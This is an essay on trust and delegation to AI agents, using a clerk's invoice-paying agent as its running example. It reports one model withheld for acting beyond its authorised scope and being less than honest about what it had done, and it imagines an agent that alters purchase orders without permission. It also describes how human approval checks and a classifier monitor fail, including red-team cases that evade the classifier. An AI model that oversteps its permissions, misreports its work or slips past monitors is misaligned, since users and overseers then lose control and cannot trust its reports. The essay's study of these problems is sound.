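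Most people readily talk about trusting machines. They say they do not trust a robot vacuum cleaner to do the corners, or that they trust a phone's battery to last through a run. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as natural but rejected the same sentence about the moon or the number five. Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people think AI can have good intentions.

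The contrast is weaker evidence for that than it first appears, because Nguyen would also expect the sentences about the moon and the number five to sound odd. Hardly anyone has built either into a daily routine. A sentence about a climbing rope or a calendar would be a better test. If it sounded as natural as the one about AI, that would suggest people can find the AI sentence natural without crediting AI with intentions. Usage also cannot settle whether machines are proper objects of trust, since a sentence may sound natural and still rest on a mistake about what machines are like.

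Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed a questionnaire that divides trust into two dimensions. Performance trust covers reliability and capability, with items such as "can count on" and "skilled". Moral trust covers sincerity and ethicality, with items such as "authentic" and "has integrity". A clerk could rate the agent high on performance and low on ethicality if it pays every invoice correctly but gives priority to suppliers who pay its maker a commission.

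Whether trust depends more on performance or morality varies by system. In another preprint that Everett and colleagues describe, people rated 20 AI systems. Their overall trust depended more on performance for Google Maps and more on morality for autonomous killer drones. This fits the finding that people strongly disapprove of autonomous weapons in military strikes, even though they might be more efficient than soldiers.

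Everett and colleagues stress that moral trust requires only that people judge the machine as if it had morals, whether or not it does. A low integrity score may also reflect a judgement about whoever built or deployed the machine. A respondent who calls a drone unethical might mean that it would kill civilians, or that the army should never have bought it. To tell these judgements apart, researchers would have to ask separately about the machine and the people behind it.

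### Blame and distrust

Ryan objects to the word "trust" partly because people who speak of trusting AI may come to overrate what it can do and lose sight of the responsibility of the companies that make it. Pepijn Al similarly argues that such language may suggest that developers share their responsibility with the machine or have none. If the clerk's manager says "we trusted the agent and it let us down", he may be diverting attention from his own decision to switch off the bank's checks.

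Everett and colleagues report experiments that seem to support this concern. In a simulated drone strike, participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system assisted them. In simulated flights, people who received automated recommendations made more errors, both by failing to act and by acting wrongly. These experiments show that people may feel or act less responsibly when a machine helps them, but not that the word "trust" causes this. Testing that would require giving people the same machine and varying only how the experimenter describes it.

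The dispute has spread to the phrase "trustworthy AI", which the European Commission used in its ethics guidelines. Some critics call the phrase conceptual nonsense and say it lets companies look responsible without accepting real obligations. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, notes that several AI ethicists reject it on philosophical grounds. *Keep Trusting* defends using it to name the ethical and value-laden aspects of how people design and use AI systems.

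Viehoff thinks critics of applying the word "trust" to machines overlook a drawback of banning it. If machines are not the sort of thing people can trust, people cannot distrust them either. The claimant whose benefit depends on a program's score might say that she distrusts the program, and an official could answer that she is confused about the concept. She could restate her complaint as distrust of the office and doubt about the program's reliability, but she should not have to know the philosophical literature to have her complaint taken seriously.

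Viehoff concludes that either concept would work if everyone adopted it knowingly. Problems arise when people apply the word to machines, as Nguyen does, while keeping the feelings and the assumptions about responsibility that come with trusting a person. The practical remedy is to state who is responsible for what. The clerk can say she trusts the agent with standard invoices, as long as her contract and her firm's rules also state who pays when it makes a mistake.

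### Designs that invite warmth

A friendly manner can encourage this mixture. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants watched videos about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Those who saw the models presented as companions credited them with more developed cognitive and emotional capacities than the other participants did. Videos presenting the models as machines or tools changed people's attitudes towards the models but not their beliefs about how much of a mind the models had.

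On Baier's or Jones's view, such a presentation could mislead people by inviting them to be optimistic about a goodwill that the program does not have. If the payment agent greets the clerk by name and tells her that it cares about her suppliers, she may be slower to suspect that it favours some of them.

Nguyen's account points to a danger that doesn't depend on warmth. People rarely think that a calendar or a search engine cares about them, yet they let it direct their attention without questioning it, and its makers can change how it works without users noticing. He calls people technologically gullible if they build new devices into their lives too readily, and his examples include smartwatches whose daily scores can change what a person wants from exercise. A payment agent with a plain grey screen and no name could affect the clerk in the same way. If it always listed the cheapest invoices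 first, she might gradually come to treat them as the most urgent.

### When the facts do not change the feeling

Nguyen's example of a novice climber suggests that trust is more than an estimate that better information would correct. She has read that modern ropes do not break in normal use, and she has chosen a careful partner to hold the other end. Halfway up the wall she is relying on both, but she cannot stop worrying about them. Nguyen makes the same point with his own car accident. After another driver lost control and hit him head-on, he judged the average driver to be as considerate as before and relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer drive without suspicion.

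A defender of the cognitive view could say that the climber does not fully believe what she has read, or that the accident changed Nguyen's estimate of the danger without his admitting it. This may be true of some people, but it would be strange to insist on it for a climber who would bet a large sum that the rope will hold and still grips the rock too hard.

A clerk in this state may know that the agent is 99% accurate on standard invoices and still process them all herself after one frightening error. If half the invoices are standard, that costs her firm 200 euros per hundred invoices, and showing her the accuracy figure again is unlikely to help. The opposite case, which costs just as much, is a clerk who is fond of the agent. She may know that it is only 95% accurate on irregular invoices and delegate them anyway, because she no longer thinks of that figure when one arrives.

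Nguyen describes a method by Arno Ilgner for easing climbers' fear of falling. The climber jumps off just above her last anchor point until falling bores her, then repeats this from a little higher. The clerk could similarly delegate small invoices until she stopped thinking about them. But repetition calms people whether or not the thing they rely on is sound. The method suits climbers because others have already tested the ropes. If an agent is 95% accurate on irregular invoices and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of paying twenty of them in a row without an error. By then the clerk may feel quite comfortable with it, even though it costs her 4 euros more per invoice than paying by hand.

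## What a person must know about a machine before delegating to it

However the clerk feels about the agent, she still has to choose which invoices to give it. Lee and See's list of purpose, process and performance covers what a machine can be transparent about, but not how much of this she needs to know, which depends on what she is doing when she delegates.

### From delegation to transparency

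A person who delegates to a machine needs whatever information about it would change what she delegates. When a clerk has an agent pay invoices, her firm loses money if the agent pays the wrong account. If she entered an invoice by hand, she would see that the amount was in Swiss francs and slow down, but she loses that chance when she delegates the payment. Unless she watches the agent, she can prevent a loss only by choosing well, before it acts, which invoices to hand over. She cannot do that if she lacks information that would have changed her choice.

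This conclusion doesn't require people to understand how their machines work. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) survey ways of designing autonomous systems so that users trust them appropriately, in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*. Drawing on earlier work by Miller, they argue that once someone has delegated a task, transparency is less about how the machine does it than about whether it can do it as she intends. Her intentions include constraints as well as a goal. The clerk wants the agent to pay the invoices, but also to pay each one only once and to leave the firm's credit line alone.

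The argument applies most directly to someone who both bears the loss and makes the decision. If the clerk's employer pays for the errors, the employer also needs the information to set rules about what she may delegate. The benefit claimant has no say in whether the welfare office uses its program, so information about the program cannot change what she delegates. She may have a right to that information so that she can contest her score, but this right needs a separate argument.

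A person can need information without having a right to it. The buyer of a used car needs to know about the brakes whether or not the seller has to tell him. To show that the agent's maker owes the clerk an answer, one would have to add, for example, that the maker already knows the answer and that the clerk could learn it only by losing money.

### A test of relevance

The argument supplies a test. A fact about a machine is relevant to a delegator if learning it could change which cases she hands over, what conditions she sets, or when she takes the task back. Decision theory also gives a measure of how relevant it is:

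value of an answer = lowest average cost without it − lowest average cost with it

Before she asks, the clerk has to average the second term over the answers she thinks possible. If she would do the same thing whatever the answer, the answer's value is zero. By this standard, the number of parameters in the agent's language model is probably worthless to her. Learning that the agent is 99.6% accurate on Mondays and 99.4% accurate on Tuesdays is also worthless, because both figures are well above the 97% at which she would do as well by hand.

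The test depends on the possible answers as well as the actual one. An audit that confirms what the clerk already believed won't change what she does, but it was still relevant because a bad result would have stopped her.

She can apply the test without already knowing that the agent handles foreign currencies badly. She only has to see that it might, and that she would then process those invoices herself. The test doesn't help with failures that nobody has thought of, because she can't ask about them.

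### What an average hides

Earlier calculations divided the clerk's invoices into standard and irregular ones. Suppose instead that the agent has trouble with foreign currencies. It is right on 99.5% of ordinary invoices, which make up 90% of the total, and on 74.5% of foreign-currency invoices, which make up the rest. Its average accuracy is still 97% (0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 74.5%).

| | Ordinary invoices | Foreign-currency invoices |
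|---|---|---|
| Share of all invoices | 90% | 10% |
| Agent's accuracy | 99.5% | 74.5% |
| Average cost if the agent pays | 1 euro | 51 euros |
| Average cost if the clerk pays | 6 euros | 6 euros |

If the clerk knows only the average, she expects to lose 6 euros per invoice whether she delegates everything or nothing. If she knows the split, she delegates the ordinary invoices and pays the foreign-currency ones herself, which lowers her average cost to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.50 euros per invoice. Knowing the split saves her 4.50 euros per invoice, even though the agent has not improved.

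She doesn't need the exact figures to get this saving. A one-line warning that the agent does worse on foreign-currency invoices would be enough. Its average accuracy equals her threshold of 97%, so it must be below the threshold on those invoices and above it on the others. If the average were 98%, the warning would not be enough, since the agent might be above the threshold on both kinds.

More detail can still help, but it usually saves less. Suppose that half of the foreign-currency invoices print the amount in two currencies, and that the agent is right on 50% of those and 99% of the others. A clerk who knows this can delegate the others too, at 2 euros each instead of 6. This saves another 20 euros per hundred invoices, compared with 450 for the first piece of information. A further detail is worth having only if it saves more than it costs to collect and read.

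The information is useful only if she can act on it. If her accounting software sends all the day's invoices to the agent in one batch, she has to delegate all of them or none, and both cost 6 euros per invoice. Knowing the split then saves her nothing until she can separate the invoices. Similarly, learning that the agent fails on invoices with a misprinted account number wouldn't help her if she couldn't tell in advance which numbers were misprints.

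### Purpose, authority and stopping

Accuracy figures measure how often a machine does what its testers wanted, which may differ from what the user wants. The clerk therefore needs to know what the agent's makers built it to do. If they built it to pay approved invoices, they may have counted every approved invoice it paid correctly as a success, even a forged one. A clerk who had assumed that the agent also looks for forgeries would, on learning this, start checking for them before handing invoices over.

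The same machine may suit one user's purpose and not another's. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a highly lethal attack drone. An army fighting another army might find it trustworthy because it kills reliably, while a peacekeeping force might find the same drone untrustworthy because killing is not the force's mission.

The limits of the agent's authority determine how much a mistake can cost. The figure of 200 euros applies only if an error affects a single payment. If the agent is also allowed to update suppliers' bank details, it could record a wrong account number and pay ten invoices to it before anyone notices, and that one mistake would cost 2,000 euros. The clerk might then withdraw its permission to change bank details but still let it pay invoices. She would not think of this if she knew only the agent's accuracy, which is the same whatever else the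 agent is allowed to do.

She also needs to know how to stop the agent. If it makes ten payments an hour and starts getting every one wrong, each hour of delay costs 2,000 euros. A clerk can safely delegate more if she can stop the agent from her own screen than if she has to telephone the maker and wait until the next morning. She also needs to know what happens when it stops. If it stops halfway through a batch without a list of what it has paid, she may pay some invoices twice when she takes over.

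### A ship in the wrong mode

A user can know all of these facts before delegating, but a machine's current state can change afterward. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traces the accident to a loose cable.

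The officers had left the steering to an autopilot, which took the ship's position from a satellite receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna separated enough to interrupt the signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and current, which were slowly pushing the ship west. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read that flag, so the autopilot kept steering by the estimates.

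The receiver also signaled to the officers, chirping for one second and then displaying the letters "DR" and "SOL", which they knew how to interpret. But the receiver stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch worked, and the map on the console looked the same as before. According to Lee and See, the ship was off course for 24 hours, but the ship's automatic log shows that the receiver lost the satellites for good more than 33 hours before the grounding, and no officer noticed in that time.

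This information clearly meets the test of relevance, because an officer who knew that the satellite receiver was only estimating the ship's position could have switched the autopilot to Loran-C, or at least compared the two positions. Loran-C was a separate system that used radio stations on land. It showed the correct position where the ship ran aground, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier.

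The officers also misunderstood when their alarm would fail. It sounded when the receiver's position was more than 200 metres from the one the autopilot had calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were almost identical and the alarm stayed silent. On earlier voyages, the alarm had usually sounded and the map had jumped about when the satellite signal was poor, so the officers had reason to think they would notice a fault. The master had them plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the same receiver.

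Better information alone might not have saved the ship. Lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer did nothing. He also told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not. The NTSB named his inaction as part of the probable cause, along with the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training and poor design. Still, the receiver had a switch for an external alarm that the installer had never connected. The investigators concluded that this alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda, when they had a day and a half to correct the course.

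### When a track record is enough

Some philosophers would say that the clerk does not need to know how the agent works. Wood argues that trust does not require transparency, and imagines an opaque military system that has passed tests under many conditions and has always done what its designers wanted. People could reasonably call it capable and reliable. If it also held back whenever a target was unclear, they might call it ethical. They could then trust it in three of the four respects that Malle and Ullman's questionnaire covers, without knowing how it reaches its decisions.

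Wood adds that people trust one another without being able to observe one another's thinking. A manager who lets a colleague pay the invoices relies on his record, without knowing what happens in his brain when he reads an account number. It would be inconsistent, and perhaps unfair, to demand more of machines.

Much of this agrees with the test of relevance. The clerk saved 450 euros per hundred invoices by learning where the agent does badly, and she did not need to know why. A record divided by type of invoice counts as transparency in the broad sense used here, so Wood's claim is best read as saying that she does not need to know how the agent works. That is right for a common task that stays the same, but it becomes harder to defend when conditions change or failures are rare.

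For example, the agent had never handled a credit note, so the clerk could not have learned from its record that it might pay one, but could have learned this from its rule for matching amounts. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem. The NTSB suggests that after the receiver had worked reliably for three and a half years, they may have stopped thinking it necessary to compare two sources of position. But the antenna had been working during those years, so the receiver's record was little evidence of how it would perform when it was estimating the ship's position.

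A rare but expensive fault can take years of use to rule out. Suppose the agent occasionally sends a supplier's whole outstanding balance to the wrong account, at a cost of 20,000 euros. If this happens once in 1,000 payments, it adds an average of 20 euros to the cost of each payment, far more than the clerk saves by delegating. Yet the agent has a 37% chance of making 1,000 payments without the fault appearing. To be 95% confident that the fault costs her less than 1 euro per payment on average, she would need about 60,000 payments without it, which would take more than eleven years at a hundred payments a week.

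A maker with a thousand customers like her could record the same number of payments in a week, so makers could answer this objection to the track-record view by pooling and publishing their records. The clerk would still have to judge whether the other firms' invoices resemble hers. Inspecting how the machine works may not reveal a fault either, because an engineer can read a program and miss it, and systems that learn from data may have no readable rule to inspect.

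The comparison with people also has limits. A manager knows much about how her colleagues fail, since she is a person herself. She can expect a colleague who has never seen a credit note to ask about it, but she can't assume that a program will, because its mistakes may be unlike any that a person would make. Every copy of a program may also have the same fault, whereas one colleague's bad habit is limited to him. Wood makes a similar point about networked military systems, in which a single mistake can spread across many machines.

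### Learning a machine by handling it

In addition to using test results, Wood's main proposal is that people should treat opaque AI systems somewhat as soldiers treat combat dogs, and think of themselves as handlers instead of users. A handler can't explain what happens in a dog's brain, but after training with it she has a sense of when it is likely to misbehave. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing far less about animal behaviour. On this view, the people who will work with an AI system should take part in its training, see the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. If they buy a finished system instead, they won't know the signs that it is about to go wrong, just as someone who buys a fully trained dog can't expect it to obey.

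The clerk could use part of this method. Before letting the agent make real payments, she could test it on fifty old foreign-currency invoices that she has already paid correctly. At 74.5% accuracy, she should expect about thirteen mistakes, so she would discover its weakness in an afternoon even if the maker had never mentioned it. If she deliberately included invoices with two currencies, she might also discover the cause.

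Familiarity gained in normal use is less dependable. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on its bridge, but what he had learned about the alarm was wrong for the failure that occurred. This is consistent with Wood's advice that handlers push a system to its limits, which the ship's training did not do. The NTSB notes that the second officer had learned the equipment by watching others and using it in routine conditions, so he probably had little experience of malfunctions. If the officers had once unplugged the antenna and watched the console, they would have seen that the map did not change and the alarm did not sound.

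Even deliberate attempts to break a system mostly reveal failures that are fairly common or that someone has imagined. Wood accepts that an AI system's behaviour in new environments remains uncertain, and wants handlers to consider this when deciding whether to use it. Unlike a dog, the system can also change overnight through an update. To address this, Wood proposes involving handlers in repairs and retraining. A clerk with an ordinary subscription has no such role, so she at least needs to know when the system has been updated in order to run her fifty invoices again.

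Wood argues for the proposal but doesn't test it experimentally. The proposal leaves open how much training a handler needs before her sense of a system predicts its mistakes better than a simple table of error rates does. Wood acknowledges that explanations can help a handler who already knows a system well, though they may give her a false sense of security.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some of this information for systems it classes as high-risk. The clerk's payment agent would probably not fall into that class, but the welfare office's scoring program would, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

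Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

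These requirements match the test of relevance fairly well. If the payment agent were covered, a maker who knew it had trouble with foreign currencies could not advertise 97% accuracy without disclosing the problem. The two articles are more useful to a delegator than the Act's general language about trustworthy AI, which Wood criticises for lacking any systematic account of trust. Providers can supply accuracy figures and a stop button without settling what trust is. But the articles help mainly with what the provider knows or could foresee. The information also goes to the welfare office and not to the claimant, who has to look to other parts of the law.

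These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including decisions about benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Staying within authorised scope

Neither article directly addresses how reliably a system keeps to the actions its user has authorised. This has become a practical concern with software agents. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, but worse than its immediate predecessor on what the company calls "scope authorization".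 It continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and had not done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which the company means giving up when a task becomes difficult. Suppose an agent that pays invoices receives one for 10 euros more than the order. A lazy agent might set it aside. An agent that exceeds its scope might log in to the purchasing system, raise the amount on the order, and pay. The second agent would complete more payments, and if the supplier was owed the extra 10 euros, its measured accuracy would improve too. A user who chose between them by accuracy would pick the agent that was changing her firm's orders without permission.

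She could hardly find this out by looking, because a tendency to overstep is not visible until the agent acts on it, which may happen only in unusual situations. If it happened once in 10,000 tasks, a clerk with a hundred invoices a week would wait almost two years, on average, to see it. Companies can test many more tasks. OpenAI reports that its tests of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, included a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks, in which such a tendency would show up about five times. The company says that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

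For this part of trustworthiness, users depend on someone else's tests. OpenAI's decision to give up a launch planned for the following weeks is some evidence that such tests can stop a release. But OpenAI both set the standard and ran the tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it told users about its work. A clerk would want to know what that standard is. A model that oversteps once in 10,000 tasks may be acceptable for drafting letters and unacceptable for making payments, so a single pass or fail isn't enough for every user to decide whether to delegate.

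OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that early testers found the model wrote cleaner code that needed fewer rounds of revision. This helps a programmer judge the model's competence when deciding what to delegate, but a model that writes cleaner code can still use tools it has no permission to use.

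The clerk can rely less on such tests by limiting what the agent can do. If its bank login works only for suppliers on an approved list, the agent can't pay anyone else through that login, however it interprets her instructions. She then has to know that the bank enforces the list and that the agent can't edit it or move money any other way.

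## Whether watching the machine defeats the purpose of delegating

The clerk gave the agent her invoices to pay so that she would have time to close the month's accounts. Suppose the agent's maker adds a screen that shows each payment as the agent prepares it, with the reasons for it. If reading about each payment takes as long as making it herself, delegating saves her no time for the accounts.

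Christopher Miller, who designs ways for people to supervise automated systems, argues that people often hand work to a machine because they are short of time. Reading about what it is doing then uses the attention they hoped to free, when they have least to spare. Sometimes the information can't reach them because an enemy is jamming the radio or the machine is in deep space. Miller accepts that people generally work better with a machine when they can see what it is doing and why, but he notes that the experiments behind this finding rarely examined how much work the extra information adds at busy times.

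### Planning before and reviewing after

Miller's remedy, which he calls displaced transparency, is to move much of the information to quieter times. While planning the task, people can learn what the machine will do, and when they review the work, they can find out what it did.

He uses three levels of transparency that Chen and colleagues set out in 2014 to show how much a plan can convey. Level 1 covers what the machine is doing and trying to achieve, level 2 covers why, and level 3 covers what to expect next, including how likely it is to fail.

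Miller imagines a supervisor who plans a reconnaissance mission with a subordinate, which could be an unmanned aircraft. They agree that it will spend an hour flying to an area and another hour searching it. If it has found a target by then, it will monitor the target for an hour; otherwise it will fly on to the exit point. Forty-five minutes in, the supervisor has heard nothing but can still answer a question at each level.

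| Level | Question | What the supervisor can infer from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | It is on its way to the search area |
| 2 | Why? | It has to get there before it can search |
| 3 | What will happen next? | It will start searching in 15 minutes |

The plan also shortens later messages. If the aircraft reports after two hours that it is monitoring, the supervisor can infer that it found a target. The clerk could similarly plan for her agent to pay the ordinary invoices between nine and eleven, in order of due date, and set aside any that don't match their orders. At ten o'clock she would know roughly how far it had got without checking.

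Miller draws on research about people for the review afterwards. A meta-analysis of 46 samples and 2,136 participants by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average. People who discuss a mistake can avoid it next time, but the clerk's agent may repeat it until someone changes its instructions or its maker retrains it. The clerk's review therefore mostly teaches her what to delegate in future.

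### Delegation by shared plans

Planning takes time too, so it helps to have plans that both parties already know. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) compares these to plays in American football. In a "Hail Mary", several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws one of them a long pass. The name sets the goal and the rough method, and the players work out the rest. A captain can add more specific instructions, but this takes longer. Miller and his colleagues have built software called Playbook that lets people delegate to machines in this way.

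Once both sides know the plan, the supervisor mainly needs to hear about departures from it. In Miller's example, a senior anaesthetist overseeing several others reviews their plans at the start, gets occasional updates, and wants to be interrupted only for significant deviations. An agreed plan also makes failures easier to diagnose. If the clerk's agent pays an invoice she told it to hold, she can ask whether it received the instruction, whether it interpreted "hold" as she did, and whether it was able to comply.

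This method depends on unstated background rules and priorities, which Miller calls a "backplane". A captain does not have to tell his players not to shoot their opponents, because they share the rules of football and of society. Machines have only as much of this backplane as their designers build in. Some drones, for instance, return to a set point when they lose the control signal. A clerk who tells her agent to pay every approved invoice by Friday may assume that it won't overdraw the account to do so. Miller would want the agent to warn her before it starts if the plan would break such a limit, but it can do that only if its designers anticipated the limit.

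### When events leave the plan

Miller acknowledges that a supervisor who relies on a plan can be wrong about what is happening. If the aircraft meets a headwind and cannot report it, she will think the aircraft is searching when it is still on its way. If it can report the headwind, their shared plan helps her work out the consequences because it specifies what was supposed to happen next.

The problem is worse when the machine does not detect that it has left the plan. On the *Royal Majesty*, a rule that the autopilot should report only deviations would not have helped, because the autopilot calculated that there were none. Miller draws on work by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who treat explanation as a way to align two parties' mental models. People ask for an explanation when they notice a mismatch, but may not ask when they wrongly assume that the models match. A shared plan could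 make them more likely to assume this.

When her agent is silent, the clerk therefore can't tell whether it is working normally, has stopped, or is paying a forged invoice that matches a real order. If it sent a short message every half hour, she would know if it had stopped. To find the forgery, she needs information from outside the agent, which she could get by calling the supplier. Miller concedes that a review after the action comes too late to correct it.

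Miller suggests an experiment to test his proposal. A person sends a robot to fetch a medical kit from one of several rooms along a corridor, and the experimenters vary what the person and the robot each know about where the kits are and how the robot chooses. He predicts that people who align their expectations with the robot's beforehand will need less time, effort and communication to understand what it is doing, and will better predict its behaviour in situations nobody foresaw. He and his colleagues had not yet run the experiment when he published the idea in 2018. An earlier study with the same scenario found that a robot made better decisions when it modelled a person's plans, but Miller's proposal is about the person's knowledge of the robot.

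### What a check is worth

Whether the clerk should watch the agent depends partly on how many errors she would catch. Suppose she checks each payment before it goes out and catches 80% of the agent's errors. If she delegates everything, errors would cost 6 euros per invoice without checks, so checking saves 4.80 euros per invoice. If she delegates only the ordinary invoices, on which the agent is 99.5% accurate, errors would cost 1 euro per invoice without checks, so checking saves 0.80 euros.

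Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than it saves. Suppose each check takes a quarter of the time she needs to pay an invoice by hand, so that a check costs 1 euro. The table gives the average cost per invoice across all her invoices, including the foreign-currency ones, which she pays by hand in the last two rows.

| What she delegates | Share of errors she catches | Saving per check | Average cost per invoice |
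|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | No checks | None | 6.00 euros |
| Everything | 80% | 4.80 euros | 2.20 euros |
| Everything | 20% | 1.20 euros | 5.80 euros |
| Ordinary invoices | No checks | None | 1.50 euros |
| Ordinary invoices | 80% | 0.80 euros | 1.68 euros |

If she doesn't know where the agent does badly, checking is well worth it, at least while she stays alert. If habit cuts her catch rate to 20%, a check saves 1.20 euros and costs 1 euro, so she gains almost nothing. She does best by choosing the right invoices to delegate and then leaving the agent alone. Checking doesn't make up for delegating the wrong ones. On foreign-currency invoices, errors cost an average of 51 euros per invoice, and catching 80% of them would still leave an average loss of 10.20 euros, more than the 6 euros it costs her to pay such an invoice by hand.

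These figures assume that the agent's accuracy stays the same. If an update lowered its accuracy on ordinary invoices to 97%, each check would again save 4.80 euros, but a clerk who never checked them would not know to start.

### What people do with approval prompts

The drop in the clerk's catch rate is an assumption, but there is now some evidence about how carefully people check software agents. Much of it comes from Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code. By default, it used to ask for the user's approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

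In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. According to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an unofficial summary, that share rises to over 40% among experienced users, who also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each action in advance. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that the agent also paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

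Growing trust may not explain all of this. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study, includes the caveat that manual approval was the default. Some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. Those who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it, leaving the satisfied ones among the experienced users.

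Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To measure how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

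If the clerk caught 13.6% of the agent's errors, a check would save her 0.82 euros when she delegates everything, less than the 1 euro it costs. If she caught 5%, it would save 0.30 euros. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than she would be with her firm's money. The decline over a session may not be due to habit alone, because the people who reached fifty prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

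Other research suggests that habit does play a part. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watching for rare signals detected far fewer of them within half an hour. It also describes *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 code reviews involving AI agents. Over time, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which changes were safe. Distinguishing between these explanations would require counting the errors they missed.

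Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. This fits Miller's idea that people can judge a machine's intentions better before it starts work. However, a plan contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one because they have changed their minds about what they want. An experimenter could test whether people notice danger in plans by inserting a harmful step into some of them, as Anthropic did with single commands.

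### Letting another program watch

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic uses a separate classifier program to check each action and block those that look destructive or irreversible or that reach outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In August 2026, this became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In the comparison with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

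That is a large difference, but the comparison comes from the company that sells the product, and it covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, and the announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

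If the clerk delegated everything and had a program that caught 89% of payment errors, the program would save 5.34 euros per invoice without taking her attention. She would depend on the checking program, as Baier's buyers of protection depend on their guards. If the same company built both programs, they might also fail on the same invoices. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

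### Whether reading explanations is a form of watching

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, argue that explanations are unlikely to reduce the need for checks, even though a clerk who understood the agent could feel safe leaving it alone. Like Taddeo, they connect trust with the absence of supervision, which in full trust results from a belief that the trustee is trustworthy. Explanations therefore foster trust only if they give the user good reason to believe that the system is reliable and she monitors it less because of that belief.

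They doubt that explanations do either. Like Wood, they think a good record can establish reliability. They argue that an opaque system that has succeeded in many varied cases deserves more confidence than an explainable one that has handled only a few. A user who reads an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is already monitoring the system.

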